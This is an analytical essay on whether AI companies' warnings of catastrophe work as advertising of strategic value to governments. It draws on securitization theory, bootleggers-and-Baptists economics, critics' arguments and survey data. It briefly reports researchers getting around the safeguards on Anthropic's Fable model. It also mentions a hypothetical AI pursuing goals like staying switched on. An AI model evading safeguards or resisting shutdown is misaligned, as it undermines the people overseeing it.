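# Do AI Companies' Warnings of Catastrophe Advertise Their Strategic Value to Governments?

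## What the argument claims, step by step

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often warn that their own products could help cause mass harm. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Critics suspect that these warnings also advertise the products to governments, because a government may want to use a technology dangerous enough to threaten its country, or at least to keep it out of other hands.

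Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it listed national security among the things at stake. Alongside the warning, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to the model for defensive work.

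An official could read this warning as an alarm, because the software that runs hospitals, banks and ministries is full of holes and attackers will soon have a tool that finds them. The same official could read it as a statement of power, because foreign adversaries run many of the same operating systems and the tool could also find ways to break into theirs. Officials seem to have had both reactions. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the thinking of several US intelligence agencies, who did not specify whose networks they meant: "They want secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well." Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) described talk within the agencies about how such tools might help both friendly and adversary forces. This evidence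 is thin because it comes from anonymous sources. But Anthropic itself gave officials grounds for both readings. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities before the launch.

### Three kinds of claim

A catastrophic capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can, or soon will, make mass harm possible. The Mythos announcement is an example about cyber offence, meaning breaking into computers and networks. Other claims concern biological uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives someone trying to make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could enable "bioterrorists to create biological weapons", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against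 unilateral AI control*. Others concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the prospect that nobody could control it. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same session, "We could lose control of the future to AI."

These claims would interest governments for different reasons. An intelligence agency could immediately use a machine that finds software flaws. Most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so in that field a developer can openly offer them only defence, in the form of advance notice of what its models can do and safeguards against misuse. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and its value to a state comes from the fear that another state will have it first. The argument about advertisement therefore fits cyber offence best and needs more support for the other two.

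### The five links

Stated in full, the argument is a chain:

1. A developer announces a catastrophic capability.
2. Officials read the announcement as a sign of strategic power.
3. The developer comes to look indispensable for forecasting the danger or defending against it.
4. The issue leaves ordinary politics, and officials begin to handle it as a matter of security.
5. The state gives the developer patronage: contracts, computing power or energy, privileged access, protection from rivals or rules, or simple deference.

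The argument needs all five links to hold, so it is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. Government patronage alone also proves little, because a ministry may buy a language model simply because it drafts memos well. Contracts like those the Pentagon signed with frontier developers in 2025 support the argument only if the warnings contributed to them.

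None of the listed steps depends on the warning being true. A false warning could start the chain, but an accurate one would probably work better because officials can ask their own experts to check it.

Nobody disputes that AI developers issue warnings of catastrophe. In the most famous, from May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is harder to establish that officials read such statements as signs of power, because many of them already saw AI as a source of power. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly, the day before Altman and Amodei spoke, that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead,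 while promising to encourage AI and not rein it in. A government can evidently value AI as a national asset without taking the developers' warnings seriously, and in that case the warnings may have had no effect as advertising.

Project Glasswing illustrates the claim to be indispensable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that many of the new partners maintain code on which governments and other organisations rely, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A private company thus decides who gets early use of a tool that, by its own account, bears on the safety of whole populations. Yet if such abilities are about to spread, as the company warns, its special value is a head start that will run out. Clément Delangue, co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gave the Security Council an example of a substitute.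 He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it relied on a Chinese model in its defence because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

Officials can believe a company's warnings and still deny it patronage. When Anthropic briefed the US government on Mythos, the government was trying to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. Platformer reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that a judge had blocked the label while the case continued. The government was interested in the capability but tried to punish the company that had it. Defenders of the argument can reply that a government wouldn't bother to coerce an unimportant supplier. That reply has some force, but in making it they keep the claim that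 warnings advertise strategic value and give up the claim that they bring patronage.

### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

Securitization theory supports the fourth link. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

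Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the parts of securitization. A securitizing actor, usually someone with power or standing, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, called the referent object, may be a state, an economy, a way of life or the climate. An audience then accepts or rejects the declaration. If it accepts, extraordinary measures become possible. In the standard examples, these range from suspending civil rights to war. An issue can be non-political, political or securitized, and it can move in either direction along that scale. The size of a danger does not determine how a state will treat it. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet most societies accept traffic deaths and have reorganised much of their law and policing around terrorism.

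The theory borrows from the philosopher of language J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Declaring a threat to survival is supposed to work similarly, except that the speech alone is only a "securitizing move". Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* that the audience decides whether to accept what the speaker proposes.

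The theory needs some adjustment to fit an AI company. In Wæver's early version, the speaker represents the state and claims for it a right to use whatever means it needs. Altman and Amodei can't claim that right and must persuade people who can, so their audience consists largely of the officials whom the theory normally treats as speakers. Stritzel lists three conditions that the Copenhagen School thought would help a move succeed: the speaker uses the language of survival and urgency, the speaker has authority with the audience, and the alleged threat has features that make it believable. Developers get their authority from knowing their own models better than anyone else does, which also makes them look indispensable. If officials stopped trusting what the companies say about their models, the companies would lose that authority and no longer look indispensable.

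Securitization theory has never explained well which audience matters, and Stritzel complains that it is often unclear when an audience counts as persuaded. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article by Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, distinguishes audiences whose consent the law requires from those whose consent the actors merely think they need. In their example, the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all backed Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance programme, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. An AI developer could likewise persuade every intelligence agency and still fail to get anything that requires a legislative vote.

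The public seems receptive up to a point. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. But people can agree that something should be a priority without accepting emergency powers over it. Trump set a different kind of limit in his UN speech, where he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI but left himself free to adopt other remedies.

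Recent papers apply the theory directly to AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats stories of existential risk as securitizing moves that mobilise attention, authority and resources. It acknowledges that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains what institutions do afterward. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), expects such moves to meet resistance where abstract talk of threats conflicts with what professionals see in their work. It expects them to be more successful where officials already think in terms of rivalry between the United States and China. If that is right, the rivalry may explain much of the influence that critics attribute to the warnings.

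### Three accusations that resemble this one

Critics of the AI companies often conflate the argument about governments with three others. The four arguments differ in whom the warning has to influence and in what the company gains, so evidence for one may not support another.

| Accusation | Whom the warning must move | What the developer gains | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise strategic value | Defence, intelligence and other senior officials | State patronage | Governments that ignore the warnings, or turn on the company |
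| Warnings attract investors | Investors | Capital at a better price | Investors who take fright, or pay no more |
| Warnings win rules that hurt rivals | Legislators and regulators | Duties too costly for smaller firms | Rules that fall mainly on the largest developers |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Press, public and legislators | Less scrutiny of products already on sale | Laws on present harms that advance regardless |

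The accusation that these warnings attract investors does not depend on how governments respond. A company that says its software will soon outdo expert hackers is also describing a large market, and investors can act on that even if every official in Washington ignores the claim.

The accusation about rivals is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself or its largest firms. If the charge is right, developers should be asking for regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues instead that officials and AI firms use the language of national security to resist oversight, on the ground that any delay helps China. He cites OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company might want strict rules for others and none for itself, but a critic who alleges both should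 give evidence for both. Abiri does expect unregulated models to put biological weapons within reach of modestly funded groups, and he objects to using security as a reason to do nothing about that danger.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. He writes that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI companies respond by pointing to a larger harm in the future. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and some months later she pressed for a weaker AI Act, the European Union's main AI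 law. This sequence fits his account, but it fits equally well with ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness, which would have reached her with or without talk of extinction. The gain he describes, lighter regulation of products already on sale, also does not require any state to think the products strategically valuable.

### Intention and effect

The claim that the warnings are advertisements can mean that developers issue them to win over the state, or that the warnings raise a developer's value to the state, whatever the developer intended. Much of the dispute comes from people who attack or defend one of these claims and believe they have dealt with the other. Proof that Amodei sincerely fears bioterrorism would weaken the claim about intention but not the claim about effect. If a government ignored every warning, the claim about effect would be false, but the company might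 still have issued the warnings to win it over.

Serious critics tend to be careful about claiming intent. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the industry's arguments weaken established safety engineering "purposely or inadvertently". Kayser-Bril doubts that the chief executives hatched a plan at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they "saw the power" of the narrative and pushed ahead. This is a middle position, in which nobody designed the warnings to sell but people who noticed that they sold had less reason to stop.

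The Copenhagen School gives little help with motives because it studies what declaring a threat does, not why anyone declares it. In *Security and the Environment*, Rita Floyd tries to fill this gap by asking who benefits. If the measures that follow protect the thing the speaker said was in danger, she infers that the speaker meant to protect it. If they do not, and the speaker gains a new purpose or a secure budget, she calls the result "agent benefiting securitisation". Her example is the Clinton administration, which described environmental decline as a threat to the American people but, on her account, did so little about it that only the administration benefited.

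Floyd's test is useful but needs care when a company gives the warning. In her example, the government both gave the warning and controlled the response. When an AI developer gives the warning, somebody else responds, so a bad response may reflect the government's wishes and be no evidence of the company's. Benefit is also a poor guide to motive, because an honest warning can benefit whoever gives it. Fire brigades, for example, get larger budgets after real fires. The company's own conduct is better evidence, above all whether it gives up money or access when its warnings imply that it should.

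The step most vulnerable to this distinction is the claim that the developer is indispensable, because an audience can accept the danger and still refuse to defer to the company that announced it. For example, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" but urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He described the race as the product of the companies' own choices.

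## The critics' case that warnings work as offers to the state

Unlike Bengio, Khlaaf and Myers West doubt much of the danger AI companies warn about. Their April 2025 paper makes the most developed argument that talk of catastrophe helps sell AI to the state. They were concerned with the state's use of AI in weapons, targeting, and infrastructure that can kill people when it fails.

### From unverified ability to strategic necessity

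Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with nuclear engineering. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, formalised the first methods for measuring how much risk a technology imposes on people and whether that risk stays below an accepted limit. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of invoking an arms race while abandoning those methods. In their account, the companies liken AI to nuclear weapons, warn of extinction and of China, and conclude that the United States must adopt AI quickly and almost everywhere.

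Warnings of extinction make the technology look more powerful than any other, and warnings about China make it look certain that an enemy will use it. An official who believes both will think it riskier to test a product slowly than to buy it untested. Neither belief requires evidence that the product can do the job the ministry has in mind, so the official comes to see an unverified ability as essential to the country. For this reasoning, Khlaaf and Myers West cite, among other texts, a January 2025 newspaper article in which Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that Trump could keep America's advantage in AI.

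Khlaaf and Myers West call the next step "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies replace the methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer substitutes, which speed AI into military use and lower the standard it has to meet. To an engineer, a safe system is one that is unlikely to harm people or its surroundings, even when it works exactly as its designers intended. AI developers tend to call a model safe if it follows its makers' intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Developers use the term for broad assurances without numbers, for example that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Engineers set numerical limits on failure. The strictest of the four grades that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows between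 one and ten failures in every 100,000 demands on a safety system.

The borrowed words help a sale because military buyers already know them. An officer who reads "safety case" in a supplier's document may assume the supplier has done the same work as a maker of reactor controls.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a related complaint about how AI is tested. An aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, but AI developers publish scores on general benchmarks, which are collections of varied tasks. Supporters of rapid adoption treat these scores as grounds for using the models in intelligence or targeting. Khlaaf and Myers West call the scores a "manufactured metric". A state can show that it has a nuclear weapon by exploding one, but AI has no equivalent demonstration, so officials cite scores instead in the rivalry with China. Because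 a general benchmark doesn't specify the job a system will do, it also can't show that the system is unfit for it. On their account, the Pentagon made the same mistake. Its Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how the military should evaluate such models, adopted the general approach, and a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it.

This criticism applies to the warnings themselves, because a developer finds out whether its model is dangerous by measuring what the model can do. The same result can serve as a warning in a safety report and as a performance figure in a sales meeting.

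One difficulty is that officials often accept that there is an AI race with China but reject the warnings of catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They take the remark as proof that the word "safety" has lost its engineering meaning. But Vance wanted more AI because of the race, and showed no sign of wanting it because it might be catastrophic. If companies are trying to persuade officials like him, then fear of China persuaded them and the warnings of extinction were an obstacle.

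The second difficulty is that some claims are easier to check than others. Khlaaf and Myers West have good reason to doubt that a benchmark score predicts how well a model will pick targets in a war. They cite the Israeli army's use of intercepts transcribed and translated by AI in Gaza, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. But a buyer can check a claim about a software flaw by reproducing it. Their paper appeared a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, and their complaint about unverifiable claims is weakest for warnings about software flaws, which interested intelligence agencies most.

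### What became of the earlier warnings

Many people who distrust the Mythos announcement feel they have heard this kind of warning before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Governments took little notice. OpenAI's large investment that year came from Microsoft, which put in a billion dollars in July, and nothing public ties the money to the warning.

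Governments noticed the warnings of 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed it stopped. In May, a one-sentence statement warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, responded in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing," a line critics have been rewording ever since. Calo knew many of the signers and thought most of them sincere. But he also made an early version of the argument about strategic value, three years before Mythos. He imagined American policymakers reasoning that if AI might end the world, the United States had better not invest too little or regulate too much and let China get there first.

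Governments' later actions only partly support Kayser-Bril's argument. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Kayser-Bril sees the lasting effect in official vocabulary. He writes that government papers on AI from the United States in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 never listed the collapse of society among the risks. The change he describes is real, but ChatGPT came out after those papers, and millions of people who had never read an open letter changed their minds about AI after using it.

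The AI Now Institute, introducing an interview with Khlaaf, notes that OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms in 2024, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each later won a Defense Department contract worth $200 million. A critic can call these contracts the payoff for the warnings. But they came two years after the extinction statement, under a different president, who had revoked the executive order that came closest to answering it.

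The response to Mythos was much faster. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, an essay in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, treats the model as Anthropic's most persuasive lobbying tool ever. In July 2025, Trump was calling AI a "beautiful baby" that the government should not stop with foolish rules. In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, the *New York Times* reported that his administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, a plan that later became voluntary. Alberto calls Mythos the true catalyst for this change. He also cites two other causes from the newspaper's report. David Sacks, the White House official most hostile to regulation, had left his post, and worry about AI and jobs had spread to both parties.

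The government's attention then turned against Anthropic. In June the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with heavy safeguards. According to Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026), researchers, apparently at Amazon, found ways around the safeguards, and the White House heard about it and judged the problem more serious than Anthropic did. Officials used export controls to demand that the company cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic said it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans and shut down access to both models for everyone.

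In the critics' history, governments took the companies' warnings more seriously each time. They ignored the warning about GPT-2, responded to the 2023 statement with a summit and reporting duties, and turned to export controls within weeks of Fable's release. It is much harder to find a case in this history of a state paying a company for its warnings.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was writing about critics, including academics and journalists, who accept a company's account of its own powers and then deplore those powers. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's mockery of Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is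 extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating the company's own pitch.

The critics Vinsel describes give free advertising to companies they dislike. When an AI developer warns about its own model, the alarm and the advertisement come from the same company, so the charge that the warning is advertising becomes more serious and harder to prove. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, had already applied the idea to AI.

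Richard Seymour made the fullest use of the idea of criti-hype in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Seymour doesn't doubt their good faith, but he thinks they have made a mistake about goals. Researchers describe a model as having a goal because the description predicts its behaviour, much as one might say that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees. The extinction argument requires a goal to be an inner cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Seymour argues that criti-hype depends on sliding from the first sense of "goal" to the second.

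He then asks why anybody would go on building something they thought had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. He answers that "the risk is the justification", because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. A company that reasons this way can present every increase in the danger as a further reason to fund it. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises a passage in which Seymour also says that unfounded threats draw opposition and regulation away from the harms that companies are already doing.

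His attack on goals is a respectable philosophical position, but it applies only to warnings that AI will act against people on its own account, not to warnings that a person could use AI to break into a power station. Seymour appears to agree, since Internazionale's summary of the harms he takes seriously includes sabotage and attacks on infrastructure through poorly protected systems. The warnings that would most interest an intelligence agency are thus close to ones he accepts. *Jacobin* itself printed a reply the next day, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which objected that the left should not dismiss real dangers because talk of them helps the industry.

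### Who is the customer?

Most people who call the warnings a sales pitch are not thinking of the state as the buyer. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, has investors and office workers in mind. He argues that a technology this expensive has to look like the most powerful in history, and that nothing looks more powerful than a technology that causes extinction. He jokes that an AI that could end civilisation ought to be able to manage an office worker's email. He was writing as OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock-market listings of around a trillion dollars. He does not accuse anyone of lying, and says the warnings are part of the pitch whether or not anyone intends them to be. Governments appear in his article mainly as absent regulators.

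At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded the teaching company Coursera, named three motives for the companies' warnings (NDTV Profit, 2026). He said that fear is good publicity, that it persuades investors a technology must be powerful, and that it helps companies get rules passed against cheaper rivals, above all models that others publish free online. The third motive involves the state as the maker of rules. In the same report, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that the warnings were partly marketing ahead of the companies' stock market listings.

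Sacks focused on regulation. In October 2025, while he still ran AI policy in the White House, he accused Anthropic on social media of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Writers on the American right have since built on the charge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry would protect the leading firms, and that METR, a non-profit that would be an obvious choice of evaluator, has funding and family ties to Anthropic's circle. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that a large company has the resources to comply with new rules and a small one may not.

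Anthropic's conduct partly fits the charge. In 2026 it circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi, a blogger who worries about AI catastrophe and disliked the bill for being too weak. An incumbent might well want a single federal rule that it had helped to write. But Sacks had complained that Anthropic was driving the state laws, and the bill would have overridden some of them.

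Sacks's charge matters to the argument about strategic value because he was one of the officials such an advertisement would have to win over, and he publicly called it a trick. In September 2026, Trump, the most senior of those officials, called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects all the accusations he hears most often, which are product hype, distraction and, most popular of all, regulatory capture. His list does not include the idea that the state is the buyer.

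Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the industry's claims speed up the adoption of AI in defence. According to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Naomi Klein calls the industry's relationship with the military a "bailout", with government contracts rescuing a business model that doesn't work. But that bailout might happen without any warnings of catastrophe.

Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* responds to an OpenAI proposal, which surfaced in mid-2026, to give the federal government a 5 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $42.6 billion. It argues that a government with such a stake would lose money whenever it restricted OpenAI, and would have a reason to care if a competitor overtook the company. It also argues that talk of extinction helps a company justify a valuation that its revenues can't. The essay concedes that the industry didn't invent the idea of AI causing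 extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were discussing years before today's AI companies had anything to sell.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard of The Intercept (2026) includes "AI war machines" among the things that the argument over apocalypse leads people to ignore. In her view, the state is already buying, and the warnings distract the public from what it buys. Khlaaf and Myers West think the warnings help persuade the state to buy. Both could be right, since the warnings may affect generals and the public differently, but evidence that the public was distracted would not show that generals were persuaded.

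### Bootleggers and Baptists

Several of these critics grant that the people giving the warnings believe them. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a fierce polemic from the right, calls most of those people "genuinely sincere". An old idea from the economics of regulation explains how the critics can concede this and keep their case.

Bruce Yandle published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. The paper starts from the observation that businesses often want the protection that rules can give them, and Yandle says London's weavers got it from a clause on cloth in Magna Carta. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), he says industry wants regulators to protect it from competition, technological change and losses. A well-made rule can do all this while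 the public believes that it serves only the public interest.

Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains the name "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers' interest alone might never have got the law passed, but the Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public. The bootleggers could profit even if every Baptist was honest and the two groups never met.

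In the AI version, researchers such as Coxon and Bengio are the Baptists, and the shareholders of the leading companies are the bootleggers. Suppose both support a rule that only approved firms may train the most powerful models. The researchers want fewer people to be able to build something terrible, and the shareholders would benefit from fewer competitors. A critic then doesn't need to ask whether Amodei sincerely worries about bioweapons, because that worry and his company's interest lead to the same law.

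Yandle's story is harder to apply when a single company, or even a single chief executive, can be both the preacher and the smuggler. An observer could tell the two apart in Yandle's example, but cannot separate the roles when Amodei calls for government testing of frontier models, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either description of him.

A more serious problem is that Yandle's theory requires Baptists and bootleggers to want the same measure. They can agree on licensing, or on keeping the strongest models from foreign rivals, but they disagree about rapid military adoption, which Khlaaf and Myers West fear most. Bengio went to the Security Council to argue against the race, and few people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone want an army to have it sooner. The theory therefore supports the charge of regulatory capture far better than the claim that the warnings win defence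 contracts. It does fit restrictive security policies such as controlled access to the best models, secrecy, and bans on exports to China. Through such policies, the state can protect a developer without buying from it.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by an economist who served in several administrations, adds that the kind of moral argument that wins varies a great deal from one administration to the next. This helps to explain how the developers talk. Under a government that scoffs at "safety" and cares about rivalry with China, a company with several honest reasons for caution will do best to lead with national security. Without lying, the company can learn which of its reasons persuade officials to meet with it, and over time it will talk to them more and more about adversaries.

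### How much of the chain has evidence behind it

One of the argument's five steps is that the companies made the announcements, which needs no proof. Another is that officials have begun to treat AI as a security matter. This was well documented by 2026, since the White House had used export controls against Anthropic. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a wider shift, in which control over AI policy has been passing from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He thinks this was bound to happen because AI now threatens the state's monopoly on violence. If he's right, the companies' choice of words mattered less than what their systems could do.

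Apart from the anonymous remarks about Mythos, the critics mostly infer, rather than show, that officials read the warnings as signs of power. Their claim that this makes developers indispensable is even weaker. If Geomblog's account of the Fable affair is right, the White House learned about the weakness in the safeguards from outside Anthropic and then rejected the company's assurance that it was minor. Officials who had believed Anthropic's warning that its model was dangerous did not accept its word that the model was safe enough to sell.

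The contracts are documented, but the critics infer that the warnings helped to win them. The government's dealings with chipmakers give reason to doubt that inference. *The Doomsday Moat* recounts that Washington took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel in 2025 and gave Nvidia licences for certain sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Intel did not get its money by warning of catastrophe, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a conference in Berlin in October 2026 that warnings of AI wiping out humanity were "cheap" and "made up". A government that considers a company strategic will find a way to support it or bargain with it, and this one came to see chips as strategic without such warnings.

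Probably nothing could count against the critics' argument in its loosest form. Critics can read government funding for a developer as a sign that the advertisement worked, and a ban on its models as proof of their value. If the company makes money from its warnings, they can say this reveals its motive, and if it loses money, they can say it did so to gain a reputation for honesty that it can use later. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes a similar pattern on both sides of the debate, where some people take the fact that developers worry most as proof that the danger is serious and others take it as proof of a commercial scheme. When Amodei was challenged in October 2026 over whether Anthropic lives up to its warnings, he listed sacrifices it had made, including delaying Mythos and clashing with the Pentagon. Zvi reports that Amodei himself said one could suggest an ulterior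 motive for each. He also listed a gift of 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. *The Doomsday Moat* had earlier called OpenAI's proposal to give the same share to the government "tribute as well as entanglement".

The argument becomes testable once a critic says in advance which officials the warning should influence, what the company should get from them, and how a company that gave no warning would have fared. The last condition matters most because it excludes benefits that every large technology company receives. A critic could predict, for example, that the developers who warn most will get better terms from the government than rivals who play the danger down. Events in the first half of 2026 went against that prediction. Anthropic, which had warned more insistently than any of its competitors, spent those months fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label and then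 lost the use of its two best models because of an export order.

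## The reply that the warnings are sincere

Defenders of the warnings argue that the fear is older than the companies and that many people with nothing to sell share it. They rarely rely on what Anthropic lost in 2026. Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this reply in October 2026 in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. He called the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false", arguing that AI experts outside the big companies worry as much as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots "would be incredibly dumb".

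Alexander says that people warned about AI years before there was a product to sell, that some kept warning after giving up a share of the profits, and that others who never had a share have warned about it too. People in these positions have no motive to invent a danger to sell a product. Readers can check most of his evidence.

### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander relies most on a survey of people who publish AI research. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace's team asked respondents how likely future advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3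 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The median had been 5 per cent in 2023. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

Alexander reports these figures accurately, but they don't show that outsiders worry as much as insiders. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it drew names from. The responses are therefore useful evidence of what academics think but a poor basis for comparing them with company staff.

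Some insiders' public statements are also much more alarming. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent without giving a date, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. AI Impacts set no deadline in its question and counted both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Advocates sometimes leave out the second possibility. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, described the AI Impacts median as a 10 per cent chance that the technology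 "kills us all".

The response rate is another weakness. Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such an email, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Even if everyone who ignored the email thought the danger negligible, about 760 published researchers would still put it at one in ten or higher. The survey can't establish what the whole field thinks, but it does refute the idea that the fear exists only inside the companies.

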